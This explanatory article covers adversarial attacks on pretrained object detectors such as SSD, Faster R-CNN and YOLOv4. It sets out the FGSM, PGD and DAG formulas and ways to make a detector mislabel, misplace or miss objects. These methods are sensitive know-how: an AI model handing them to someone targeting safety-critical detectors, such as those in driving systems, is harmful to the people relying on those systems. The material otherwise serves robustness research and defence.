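# Adversarial perturbations that change both class labels and bounding boxes in pretrained object detectors

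## What does a pretrained object detector predict, and what part of it is MobileNetV2?

Object detection means finding the objects in an image, giving each a class label such as "dog" or "bus", and marking its location with a rectangle called a bounding box. Neural networks do this in autonomous driving, video surveillance, medical imaging and other fields. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, computed to make the network make a mistake it would not make on the original image. The change can be too faint for a person to notice.

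Researchers have studied adversarial perturbations mostly on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, so an attack succeeds only if it changes that label. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways a detector can go wrong: the object goes undetected, its class label changes, or its box coordinates change. An object's label and box can also go wrong together, and understanding how requires knowing where in the network each comes from.

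### MobileNetV2 is a backbone

MobileNetV2 is an image classifier that can form part of an object detector, but it does not predict bounding boxes on its own. Sandler, Howard and colleagues (2018) designed it as a compact network for phones and other devices with little computing power. In its standard form, it takes an image of 224×224 pixels and returns one score for each class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It has only 3.4 million parameters, and its top-scoring class is correct for 72.0% of the test images. For detection, Sandler and colleagues used it as a backbone, the network that turns an image into features, and attached a detection head, the layers that turn those features into class scores and box coordinates.

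MobileNetV2 stays small by using depthwise separable convolutions and arranging them in blocks called "inverted residuals". An ordinary convolution filters the image and mixes its channels (the parallel maps of features) in a single operation. A depthwise separable convolution filters each channel by itself with a 3×3 kernel and then mixes the channels with a 1×1 kernel, which takes an eighth or a ninth of the computation. Each inverted residual block receives a small number of channels, expands that number about sixfold, filters the expanded channels and reduces them to a small number again. Where the block's input and output have the same shape, a shortcut adds the input to the output. The shortcuts therefore connect layers with few channels, whereas those in classical residual blocks connect layers with many.

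Nothing in this design is specific to bounding boxes, and the same backbone can be used with quite different heads. Huang, Rathod and colleagues (2016), in *Speed/accuracy trade-offs for modern convolutional object detectors*, treat the backbone as a replaceable part and call the rest of the detector a "meta-architecture". They paired three meta-architectures with six backbones, including the first MobileNet. *On the safety of vulnerable road users by cyclist orientation detection* (2020) uses MobileNetV2 as one of five backbones available to three kinds of detector. "An attack on MobileNetV2" might therefore mean an attack on a classifier or on any of several detectors, and a result for one need not hold for the others.

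Sandler and colleagues chose a lighter version of SSD, the Single Shot MultiBox Detector (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015), as the head. They replaced the ordinary convolutions in SSD's prediction layers with depthwise separable ones and named the result SSDLite. In one comparison of the two heads, with MobileNetV2 underneath and 80 classes to predict, this cut the detector from 14.8 million parameters to 2.1 million. Their complete benchmark model has 4.3 million parameters and scores 22.1 on COCO, a standard detection benchmark, while the original SSD has 36.1 million and scores 23.2.

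"Pretrained" also has two meanings here. A pretrained backbone has weights from training as a classifier, usually on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues started from such a backbone (an older network called VGG-16), removed its last classification layer, added new layers with random weights, and trained the whole network on images with labelled boxes. A pretrained detector has already had this second round of training, so it predicts usable boxes as downloaded. This matters for attacks because an ImageNet-trained MobileNetV2 with an untrained SSD head also outputs boxes, but they are noise, so moving them with a perturbation is not evidence that the attack works.

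### One image through the detector

SSD first resizes every image to a fixed square, which is 320×320 for the MobileNetV2 model of Sandler and colleagues. A dog in a photograph 640 pixels wide and 480 high therefore comes out a little narrow for its height. Any perturbation that an attacker added to the photograph is resized with it.

The backbone then computes feature maps, grids in which each cell describes one region of the image. Sandler and colleagues attach the first layer of the head to a 20×20 map, with one cell for every 16 pixels in each direction. The remaining layers sit on top of the backbone's last map, which is 10×10 (one cell per 32 pixels), and use that grid and coarser ones. SSD uses the finer grids to detect small objects and the coarser ones to detect large objects.

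SSD places several anchors, predefined boxes of different sizes and proportions, on every cell. Liu and colleagues, who call them default boxes, used four or six per cell, for a total of 8,732 on a 300×300 image. For each anchor, the head predicts a score for every class, including a "background" class for anchors that contain no object, and four offsets for shifting and resizing the anchor to fit the object. With COCO's 80 classes, that is 81 scores and 4 offsets, or 85 numbers per anchor. If the 20×20 grid has six anchors per cell, it alone produces 204,000 numbers.

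The offsets are relative to the anchor. For an anchor with centre $(d_{cx}, d_{cy})$, width $d_w$ and height $d_h$, and predicted offsets $t_x, t_y, t_w, t_h$, the predicted box has

$$cx = d_{cx} + t_x d_w,\quad cy = d_{cy} + t_y d_h,\quad w = d_w e^{t_w},\quad h = d_h e^{t_h}.$$

An anchor 100 pixels wide and centred at 160, with $t_x = 0.1$ and $t_w = 0.2$, becomes a box about 122 pixels wide centred at 170. Many implementations, including Huang and colleagues', also multiply the offsets by fixed constants. The scores and the offsets come from separate small filters, but both use the same features at the same cell, and training minimises a single loss that adds their errors.

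Most of the thousands of anchors cover background. The detector discards every box whose class score falls below a confidence threshold. Several boxes usually remain around the dog, because neighbouring anchors all fit it fairly well, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. Within each class, NMS keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes all others that overlap it by more than a set limit, then repeats with the next highest-scoring box that remains. The final list gives a class, a confidence and four coordinates for each box kept.

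SSD runs NMS separately for each class, so a box labelled "dog" cannot remove a box labelled "cat" on the same animal. After an attack, the final list of detections may well contain both the wrong label and the correct one.

The final list also depends on settings separate from the network's weights. To measure accuracy, Liu and colleagues used a confidence threshold of 0.01 and an NMS overlap limit of 0.45, and kept the top 200 boxes. Their example pictures show only detections above 0.6. For the related YOLO family of detectors, *Fluently Lying* (2026) gives defaults of 0.25 for confidence and 0.65 for NMS.

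### Other kinds of detector

SSD and YOLO are one-stage detectors, which predict classes and boxes together in a single pass. Some YOLO versions use anchors, while others predict the box directly.

In the first stage of Faster R-CNN, a region proposal network proposes boxes that may contain an object of any class and typically passes 300 of them to the second stage. The second stage assigns each proposal a class and refines its box. Huang and colleagues describe this refinement as class-specific, meaning that the network predicts a separate box adjustment for each class, so changing the label also changes the adjustment. In SSD, all classes share the same four offsets for each anchor.

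DETR and its successors use transformers, the architecture behind large language models, and output a set of boxes directly. During training, a procedure called Hungarian matching pairs each true object with one prediction. These detectors therefore don't use NMS (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*), so attacks that rely on disrupting it don't work on them.

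### Scoring boxes: IoU and mAP

The usual measure of how well a predicted box fits is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box $A$ and the true box $B$ share, divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

IoU runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but sits $s$ pixels to the right. The IoU is then $(100-s)/(100+s)$, which is 0.67 for a shift of 20 pixels and 0.43 for a shift of 40.

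Mean average precision (mAP) summarizes the final lists for a whole test set in one number. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) describes how to compute it. Each true object can match at most one prediction, which must have the right class and an IoU above a fixed threshold, often 0.5. Matched predictions are true positives, and the rest are false positives. One then sorts each class's predictions by confidence and, at each step down the list, records precision (the share of predictions so far that are right) and recall (the share of true objects found so far). The average precision for a class is the area under its precision-recall curve, and mAP is the mean over all classes. The COCO convention averages mAP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

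At any one threshold, a wrong label or a badly placed box turns the prediction into a false positive, and the object counts as not found. A fall in mAP therefore cannot show which of the two errors an attack caused, so Winter and colleagues use two further measures, APloc and CSR, to distinguish them.

Most of the numbers come from two datasets, PASCAL VOC and COCO. PASCAL VOC has 20 classes of everyday objects, and its 2007 test set contains 4,952 images. COCO has 80 classes, and *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) gives its size as 328,000 images with 2.5 million labelled objects. Attack experiments such as those in *Corrupting Attention* (2026) use its validation split of 5,000 images. Scores on the two datasets are not comparable. SSD with 300×300 input reaches an mAP of 74.3 on VOC 2007 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but on COCO it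 reaches 41.2 at the same threshold and 23.2 under the ten-threshold average. An mAP reported after an attack is therefore hard to interpret without the dataset, the scoring convention and the score before the attack.

### Computing a perturbation for a plain classifier

The standard attacks are easiest to follow on a classifier. Let $\theta$ be its weights, $x$ the image, $y$ the true label and $\mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y)$ the loss, which is large when the classifier is wrong. Training changes $\theta$ to make the loss small. An attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and changes $x$ to make the loss large, by adding a perturbation $\delta$ under the constraint

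$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

Under this constraint, no colour value of any pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 lets a value of 100 become anything from 92 to 108. Papers that rescale pixels to 0 to 1 write the same budget as 8/255, or about 0.031.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

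$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ has one entry $g_i$ for each colour value, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. If each value changes by a small amount $\delta_i$, the loss grows by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. The budget limits each $\delta_i$ separately, so the sum is largest when every value moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. This is why the formula keeps only the sign of each $g_i$. The loss then grows by roughly $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. A 320×320 colour image has 307,200 colour values, so tiny contributions can add up to a large change in the output. The 2014 paper takes the success of such a crude method as evidence that neural networks are too linear to resist it. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer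 Vision* (2018), FGSM produced error rates of about 63 to 69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32, so a sixteenfold increase in the budget made little difference.

The likely reason is that the gradient at $x$ describes the loss only near $x$, and one long step soon leaves that region. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

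$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{(i)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x^{(i)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps each colour value within $\epsilon$ of its value in the original image and within the valid range of 0 to 255. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) calls this loop "iterative gradient sign" and reports that it gives better results than the single step.

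Both formulas are for untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label. A targeted attack aims for a label $t$ that the attacker chooses. It replaces $y$ with $t$ and reverses the sign of the step, so that the loss for $t$ falls. Surveys of attacks on detectors by Winter and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues also use "targeted" to refer to the class the attacker wants, without specifying where the box should go.

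Computing $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ requires the model's weights. An attacker who has them can carry out a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and either sends images to the model and studies its outputs, or computes the perturbation on a surrogate model whose weights are available and hopes it transfers. Some authors add a "grey-box" category for attackers who know, for example, the architecture but not the weights. The weights of a public pretrained detector are available to everyone, so any attacker can carry out a white-box attack, at least against systems that run the detector unchanged.

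### What can go wrong for one object

An attack on a detector can cause five kinds of failure for a single object. Bolya and colleagues built TIDE to sort the errors of unattacked detectors, but its categories, which use default IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.1, also fit these failures.

| Failure | What the final list contains | TIDE category |
|---|---|---|
| Label flip | A box with IoU of at least 0.5, wrong class | Classification |
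| Box displacement | A box with IoU between 0.1 and 0.5, right class | Localisation |
| Joint error | A box with IoU between 0.1 and 0.5, wrong class | Both |
| Disappearance | No box for the object | Missed |
| Invented object | A box with IoU of at most 0.1 with every true object | Background |

TIDE has a sixth category for duplicates, meaning a second correct box on an object that already has one. The published lists of attack outcomes use different categories. Neither Winter and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues include joint errors; the closest category is "random output", for attacks that make the predictions wrong in no particular way.

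A predicted class label either flips or stays the same, but almost any perturbation moves the box, if only by a fraction of a pixel, so whether a box counts as displaced depends on the IoU threshold. The 20-pixel shift from the example above, with its IoU of 0.67, counts as correctly placed at a threshold of 0.5 and as displaced at 0.75. A report that an attack displaced 60% of boxes therefore can't be interpreted without the threshold. Once the shift in that example passes 82 pixels, the IoU drops below 0.1, and TIDE counts a missed object and a false detection instead of a displaced box. When both the class and the position are wrong, it can be unclear which object the box belongs to. Bolya and colleagues acknowledge this, and when they estimate how much such errors reduce a detector's performance, they delete the box instead of correcting it.

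A displaced box can also come from changes in class scores rather than bad offsets. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) reports that the errors TIDE counts as localisation errors arise mainly in the classification part of the detector. This may happen because many anchors propose a box for the same dog. If the best-placed one loses confidence, NMS can keep a worse-placed neighbour instead, so the reported box moves even though no single anchor's offsets changed much. The finding is for clean images and might not hold under attack.

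Whether an object counts as having disappeared also depends on the confidence threshold. A dog whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 is missed at a threshold of 0.5 but still detected at 0.25. In tests of physical attacks, *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measured a success rate of 67.2% against the detector YOLO11s at a confidence threshold of 0.1, and 83.8% at 0.7. For GDINO-Tiny, a detector that accepts class names as text, the rate rose from 4.5% at 0.1 to 81.2% at 0.4. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) assigns the TIDE types to individual boxes after NMS, so it has to count missed objects separately because they have no box.

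## How can one small perturbation change both the class and the box?

A detector computes an object's class scores and box offsets from the same features, so a perturbation that changes one output will usually change the other. To cause both errors on purpose, an attacker can run PGD as on a classifier, but replace the classification loss with the loss used to train the detector.

### The loss that the attacker raises

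A detection loss is a weighted sum of two or three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_{cls}\,\mathcal{L}_{cls} + w_{loc}\,\mathcal{L}_{loc} + w_{obj}\,\mathcal{L}_{obj}.$$

The classification term is large when boxes have the wrong class, and the localisation term when they fit badly. Some detectors also have an objectness term, which is large when the detector wrongly predicts whether a box contains any object.

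SSD has no objectness term, because its "background" class does the same job. If an anchor belongs to an object of class $y$, its classification loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the detector gives to $y$. For an anchor on background, $y$ is the background class. The localisation term applies only to anchors that belong to an object. It compares the four predicted offsets $t_m$ with the offsets $t^*_m$ that would fit the anchor exactly to the true box:

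$$\mathcal{L}_{loc} = \sum_{\text{anchors}}\ \sum_{m \in \{x,y,w,h\}} s(t_m - t^*_m), \qquad s(d) = \begin{cases} 0.5\,d^2 & \text{if } |d| < 1 \\ |d| - 0.5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The function $s$ is the "smooth L1" loss, which Girshick (2015) used in *Fast R-CNN* because it is less sensitive to outliers than squared error. Liu and colleagues divide the whole sum by the number of anchors that belong to objects. They weight the two terms equally, which they chose by cross-validation.

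*Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Choi and Tian, 2022) gives all three terms of YOLOv4's loss. The objectness term covers every predicted box, while the classification term covers only the boxes that contain an object. "Classification loss" is therefore narrower in YOLOv4 than in SSD, where it also includes the choice between object and background.

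### One PGD step

For example, an SSD detector with a MobileNetV2 backbone computes features $\phi(x)$ from a 320×320 photograph of a dog and uses them to predict the class scores and offsets of every anchor. The loss uses these raw outputs. Zhang and Wang (2019) note in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* that training leaves out NMS. An attack on the training loss also leaves it out, so the gradient carries no direct information about which box NMS will keep.

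Computing the loss also requires a list of which anchors belong to which object. SSD matches each true box to the anchor that overlaps it best, and then to every other anchor whose IoU with the box exceeds 0.5, so the dog usually has several anchors. Neither the anchors nor the true boxes depend on the pixel values, so this matching stays the same throughout the attack. The choice of background anchors can change, because Liu and colleagues keep only those with the highest loss, at most three for each matched anchor, and an attack that reuses the training code does the same. In the second stage of Faster R-CNN, region proposals take the place of anchors. The proposals depend on the image, so the matching itself can change as the perturbation grows.

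All this assumes that the attacker has the true boxes and labels. Zhang and Wang left out the VOC 2012 test set because its annotations were not available to them.

The gradient then runs backwards from the loss to the pixels. With $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, and for a detector without an objectness term,

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = J^{\top}\left( w_{cls}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{cls}}{\partial \phi} + w_{loc}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{loc}}{\partial \phi} \right).$$

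Each term gives a direction in which changing the features would increase that term. The two directions add up at the backbone, and the same matrix $J$ converts their sum into a direction for the pixels, so the change to each pixel combines the effects of the label and box terms.

PGD keeps only the sign of the summed gradient. Suppose that for one colour value the classification gradient is +0.004 and the localisation gradient is −0.001. With equal weights the sum is +0.003, so the step raises the value, which increases the classification loss and slightly decreases the localisation loss. With ten times the weight on localisation, the sum is −0.006 and the step lowers the value instead. Multiplying the whole loss by a positive constant would change nothing, but the ratio between the weights decides the direction of the step wherever the two gradients have opposite signs.

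The last operation projects the perturbation onto the budget. Choi and Tian used ten steps of size 1, so with a budget of 8, a value that kept moving in the same direction would reach its limit after eight steps and stay there for the last two.

Small steps help in attacks on detectors for the same reason as in attacks on classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) attacked Faster R-CNN with patterns that had to work across many video frames, and found that large steps along the raw gradient often stalled. They had more success with steps of a single colour level along the gradient's sign, repeated hundreds or thousands of times. One explanation they offer is that the network is linear only within very small regions of its input space.

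### How the box goes wrong

The perturbation changes the box most directly through the offsets. It alters the features at the dog's anchors, so the head computes different values of $t_x, t_y, t_w, t_h$, and the box moves or changes size.

The final box can also become wrong when every offset stays the same. Suppose the dog's true box is 100 pixels square and two anchors produce boxes of the same size. Box A is 5 pixels too far right and has an IoU of 0.90 with the true box. Box B is 40 pixels too far right and has an IoU of 0.43. Their IoU with each other is 0.48, which exceeds SSD's NMS limit of 0.45, so NMS keeps only the higher-scoring box. If A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.85, the detector reports A. A perturbation that lowers A's score to 0.80 makes the detector report B instead, and the final box's IoU with the true box falls from 0.90 to 0.43.

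A modest change in class scores may be enough to make a detector choose a worse box, because class confidence is a poor guide to box quality even on clean images. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Acquisition of Localization Confidence for Accurate Object Detection*, trained a standard two-stage detector on COCO and compared each box's class confidence with its IoU. The correlation was only 0.217 among boxes with an IoU above 0.5. NMS also deleted more than half of the boxes with an IoU above 0.9, counting only the best box for each object.

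The label can change the box more directly in Faster R-CNN, whose second stage reuses the Fast R-CNN head and predicts separate box offsets for each class. If the top class changes from "dog" to "cat", the detector applies the "cat" offsets to the same region proposal. Training never fitted those offsets to dogs, because the localisation loss uses only the offsets of the true class. How far the box moves depends on how different the two sets of offsets are, and for similar animals they may be nearly the same. The label can't change the box this way in SSD, or in the detector in *RON* (2017), which predicts one set of offsets for all classes.

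Class-specific offsets also complicate an attack on the summed loss. The localisation term pushes the "dog" offsets away from their targets. If the classification term changes the label to "cat", the detector reports a box computed from the "cat" offsets, which the localisation term affects only through the shared features. The attack may therefore have displaced a "dog" box that the detector no longer reports.

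*DetectorDetective* (Vellaichamy, Hull and colleagues, 2022) traces PGD images through Faster R-CNN and gives an example of each kind of error. In one image, the detector still finds a train but places its box wrongly. The fine-scale backbone features hardly differ from those of the clean image, but the proposal network's box adjustments on the coarsest map differ noticeably. In another image, the detector labels a bear "dog" in the same place, and in a third it finds several objects in the empty sky behind a kite. The examples are there to illustrate a visualisation tool, so they show that one attack method can produce all these errors but not how often each occurs.

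### A worked example

In this example with made-up numbers, a 100×100-pixel SSD anchor fits a dog exactly, so the correct offsets are all zero. The implementation multiplies the centre offsets by 0.1 and the size offsets by 0.2, as is common. A horizontal offset of 1 therefore moves the box by 10 pixels, and a width offset of $t_w$ multiplies its width by $e^{0.2\,t_w}$.

| Change in the offsets | Effect on the box | IoU with the true box |
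|---|---|---|
| $t_x = 3$ | 30 pixels to the right | 0.54 |
| $t_x = 3.4$ | 34 pixels to the right | 0.49 |
| $t_x = t_y = 2$ | 20 pixels to the right and 20 down | 0.47 |
| $t_w = \ln 2 / 0.2 = 3.47$ | twice as wide, same centre | 0.50 |

At an IoU threshold of 0.5, a box with a horizontal offset of 3 still counts as correctly placed, but one with an offset of 3.4 does not. The attack can also spread the change over several offsets, since two offsets of 2 lower the IoU more than a single offset of 3.

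For the label, suppose the anchor's logits (the class scores before the detector converts them to probabilities) are 4.0 for "dog" and 3.2 for "cat", with every other class well below. The label flips to "cat" if the perturbation raises the "cat" logit by more than 0.8 relative to the "dog" logit, for example by raising "cat" by 0.45 and lowering "dog" by 0.45. To cause a joint error, the same perturbation must also produce one of the box displacements in the table.

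Although 0.8 is smaller than 3.4, this doesn't show that the label is easier to change than the box, because the two numbers have different units and the unit of the offset is arbitrary. If the implementation used a factor of 1 instead of 0.1, and the weights of the last layer were ten times smaller to compensate, the detector would produce exactly the same boxes. The offset that moves the box 34 pixels would then be 0.34, but the box would be just as hard to attack.

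What matters is how strongly the pixels affect each output. By the same linear estimate as for FGSM, a budget of $\epsilon$ can change an output $z$ by about $\epsilon \|\nabla_x z\|_1$, where the norm adds up the sizes of the gradient over all colour values. The budgets at which the two errors begin are therefore roughly

$$\epsilon_{label} \approx \frac{0.8}{\|\nabla_x (z_{dog} - z_{cat})\|_1}, \qquad \epsilon_{box} \approx \frac{3.33}{\|\nabla_x t_x\|_1},$$

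where 3.33 is the horizontal offset at which the IoU reaches 0.5. If the pixels affect the offset more than about four times as strongly as they affect the gap between the logits, the box fails first. One would have to measure these gradients on the detector in question, and even then the estimate covers a single anchor. The dog has several, and NMS may simply replace a spoiled box with a good one from a neighbouring anchor.

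### Do the two tasks pull the pixels in the same direction?

To train more robust detectors, Zhang and Wang treat detection as multi-task learning, in which one network learns two related tasks, here classification and localization, and shares part of its computation between them. They argue that an attack on one task should also harm the other, because both tasks depend on the same backbone and share its weaknesses, and because NMS uses both class scores and box positions to select the final boxes.

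To measure the effect, they perturbed images for a standard SSD with a single gradient step and a budget of 8, using either the classification loss or the localisation loss. For anchors that overlapped a true object with an IoU above 0.5, they recorded how often the class was right and how well the predicted boxes fitted on average. Either attack lowered both measures. They took these measurements before NMS, so the damage must have passed through the shared part of the network, not the selection of boxes. The paper shows the results in a bar chart without printed values, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

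A short calculation shows why such cross-task damage is likely even when the two gradients agree only partly. Write $g_c$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the classification and localisation losses with respect to the pixels. A signed step on the classification loss changes the localisation loss by about

$$\epsilon \sum_i g_{l,i}\,\text{sign}(g_{c,i}).$$

If the signs of the two gradients were unrelated, the contributions would mostly cancel. But if they agree on pixels that carry 60% of the total size of $g_l$, each step of the classification attack raises the localisation loss by 20% (60% minus 40%) of what a step aimed at localisation would achieve. Over many steps and hundreds of thousands of colour values, that may be enough to change the box too.

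Zhang and Wang plotted $g_c$ against $g_l$ for each colour value and found that the two differed in their range of sizes and often in direction. They also generated many adversarial versions of one image from random starting points and mapped them in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar items close together. The examples from the two losses formed partly overlapping regions. Zhang and Wang conclude that the tasks share some directions and conflict in others.

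Choi and Tian drew the same kind of map for YOLOv4 on a street scene from KITTI, a driving dataset, and found no overlap between the classification and localisation examples. The examples from the objectness loss lay between the two groups and overlapped both. They interpret this to mean that an attack on classification or localisation will probably not affect the other, while an attack on objectness can affect all three tasks. Each map covers a single image, though, and t-SNE can exaggerate or hide the gaps between groups. Choi and Tian add that the lack of overlap doesn't rule out a perturbation that disrupts both classification and localisation.

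The detection scores after each attack are firmer evidence. In *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, Chen, Kung and Chen (2021) ran the same two attacks on SSD with ten PGD steps, and Choi and Tian ran them on YOLOv4. The scores below are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with a budget of 8.

| Detector and test data | No attack | Attack on classification loss | Attack on localisation loss | Source |
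|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD (VGG-16), VOC 2007 | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | Zhang and Wang |
| SSD (VGG-16), VOC 2007 | 75.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 | Chen and colleagues |
| SSD (ResNet-50), VOC 2007 | 80.6 | 7.0 | 6.2 | Chen and colleagues |
| SSD (VGG-16), COCO | 45.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | Chen and colleagues |
| YOLOv4, KITTI | 80.1 | 70.5 | 69.4 | Choi and Tian |
| YOLOv4, COCO traffic classes | 66.1 | 62.5 | 62.9 | Choi and Tian |

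On SSD, either loss alone can ruin the detector. Which one does more damage varies between experiments with nearly identical reported settings, so these scores don't show that either labels or boxes are generally easier to attack. Zhang and Wang report that even a much smaller budget of 2 cut their SSD's mAP from about 72 to about 4. In their example image, which used only the classification loss, the attack at that budget gave a dining table the wrong label in roughly the right place, made a horse and a person disappear, and added a chair that wasn't there. The mAP score doesn't distinguish between these errors.

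On YOLOv4 the same two attacks have little effect, while an attack on the objectness loss lowers mAP on KITTI from 80.1 to 24.3. Part of the difference from SSD probably comes from how the losses are defined. An attack on SSD's classification loss can turn an object into background or background into an object, but in YOLOv4 this takes an attack on the objectness loss. The example images in Choi and Tian's paper fit this explanation, since the objectness attack makes the detector report many objects that aren't there. KITTI also has only three classes (car, cyclist and pedestrian), so there are few wrong labels an attack can produce.

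On KITTI, ten PGD steps against the classification loss lowered YOLOv4's mAP by 9.6 points, and a single FGSM step lowered it by 9.7. Iteration normally makes an attack much stronger, so the lack of improvement suggests that this loss was a poor objective for the attack. These weak attacks are therefore not good evidence that YOLOv4's labels and boxes are robust.

### When one term dominates the sum

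The sum of the classification and localisation losses can rise a long way without both errors occurring. In the worked example, a shift of 34 pixels raises the localisation loss from 0 to 2.9. Making the "dog" and "cat" logits equal raises the classification loss only from 0.37 to 0.69, if one ignores the other classes. With equal weights, the displacement therefore adds about nine times as much to the total as the label flip does. Once "cat" is ahead, the classification loss can become the larger term. Pushing the "cat" logit 10 above the "dog" logit takes the classification loss to about 10, although the label was already wrong.

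The gradients change in a similar way during the attack. For an anchor whose box fits almost perfectly, the slope of the smooth L1 loss is close to zero, so localisation contributes little to the first steps. The slope grows with the error until the error reaches 1, then stays constant. The slope of the classification loss with respect to the true class's logit has size $1 - p_y$, which is 0.01 for a detection with 99% confidence and approaches 1 as that confidence collapses. Loss weights that balance the two terms at the start may therefore not balance them ten steps later.

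Chen and colleagues describe the same problem across objects. SSD's loss has no upper limit, so one object with a very large loss can dominate the sum while the attack fails on others in the picture. A class with many objects can also dominate. If nine chairs and one dog have the same number of anchors each, nine tenths of the anchors in the loss belong to chairs. Chen and colleagues propose capping each object's classification loss and localisation loss at 6 and averaging within each class before summing across classes. A loss at its cap has no gradient, so the remaining steps target the objects that the attack has not yet damaged. For the classification loss, a cap of 6 corresponds to a probability of about 0.0025 for the true class, far lower than a label flip requires.

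On COCO, where images tend to contain more objects and classes, the balanced attack reduced mAP to 0.3, compared with about 3 for attacks using either loss alone. On VOC, it reduced mAP to 0.6. The improvement on VOC was small in absolute terms because the simpler attacks had already brought mAP close to zero. It also varied by class. Cars kept an average precision of 9.2 under the balanced attack, but only 1.0 under the version that capped the losses without balancing the classes.

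YOLOv4 has a different imbalance between its losses. Its localisation loss combines the IoU, the distance between the box centres relative to the size of the region around both boxes, and the difference in proportions. None of these parts can exceed 1 for a given box, whereas the classification and objectness losses can grow without limit. When Choi and Tian attacked the sum of the localisation, classification and objectness losses, mAP on KITTI fell to 24.6, almost the same as when they attacked objectness alone. With a single FGSM step, attacking the sum lowered mAP by 22.0 points, compared with 27.3 for objectness alone. Adding the other two losses did not strengthen the attack and may have weakened it.

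Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, observed that attacking classification changes the classification loss much more than attacking localisation changes the localisation loss. They infer that the classification part of a detector is more vulnerable. It may be, but the classification loss is logarithmic and the localisation loss is smooth L1, so they would respond differently even if the label and the box failed equally often. Counting how often each fails would be a better test.

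No choice of weights guarantees both errors on the same object, either. The sum also rises if the dog gets a wrong label while the bus behind it gets a wrong box. An attacker who wants both errors on one object has to restrict the loss to that object's anchors and check the detections after NMS.

### Pixels outside the box

A loss restricted to one object can still produce a perturbation that extends beyond that object's pixels, because each cell of a feature map depends on a wide region of the image, its receptive field. Counting the strides and 3×3 filters in MobileNetV2 gives a receptive field 267 pixels wide for a cell of the 20×20 map used by SSDLite's first prediction layer, and 491 pixels wide for a cell of the last map. The input is only 320 pixels wide, so an anchor near the middle can respond to nearly every pixel, although distant pixels usually have less influence.

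A perturbation on the road or the sky can in principle change both the label and the box of a car, even in a two-stage detector. The second stage uses only the features inside each proposed region, but those features already contain information from outside it. Girshick notes that the receptive field of a region often spans the entire image.

Lu and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN on a photograph of a stop sign, using an objective that only lowered the "stop sign" score and had no term for the box. The detector missed the sign when they perturbed the whole image, but when they perturbed only the sign, it still found an object there and called it a vase. The same objective thus produced a disappearance in one case and a label change in the other, though this is only one photograph and the surrounding pixels may not explain the whole difference.

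## Which attacks aim at the label alone or the box alone?

An attacker can build a loss from class scores alone or from box positions alone, but the detector may also get the other output wrong or miss the object. Researchers usually report one score per detector for such attacks, which is good evidence that the attacks make detection worse but much weaker evidence about whether the errors are wrong labels, wrong boxes or missed objects.

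### Pushing every proposal towards a wrong class

Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) attacks class scores only. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) tested it on Faster R-CNN in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, where it treats each region proposal as a separate image to misclassify.

For every image, DAG first draws a random wrong class for each class. All dogs in one image might get "sofa" as their adversarial label, and all dogs in the next image "bus". For proposals $t_1, \dots, t_N$ with correct classes $l_n$ and adversarial classes $l'_n$, it then minimises

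$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[ f_{l_n}(x, t_n) - f_{l'_n}(x, t_n) \big],$$

where $f_c(x, t_n)$ is the logit of class $c$ for proposal $t_n$. If a proposal has a logit of 4.0 for "dog" and 1.0 for "sofa", it contributes 3.0 to the sum. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Classify the listed proposals and keep those that still get the correct class.
2. For these proposals, add up the gradients that raise the adversarial logit and lower the correct one.
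3. Scale the result so that the largest change to any colour value is 0.5, and add it to the image.

DAG stops when no listed proposal has its correct class, or after 150 iterations.

This design avoids some of the problems with attacking a training loss. The usual classification loss has a slope close to zero for a confident detection, but a difference between logits has the same slope at any confidence. Proposals also leave the sum once the detector misclassifies them, so they can't dominate the later steps. But any wrong top class is enough to remove a proposal, so the final label may be neither "dog" nor "sofa".

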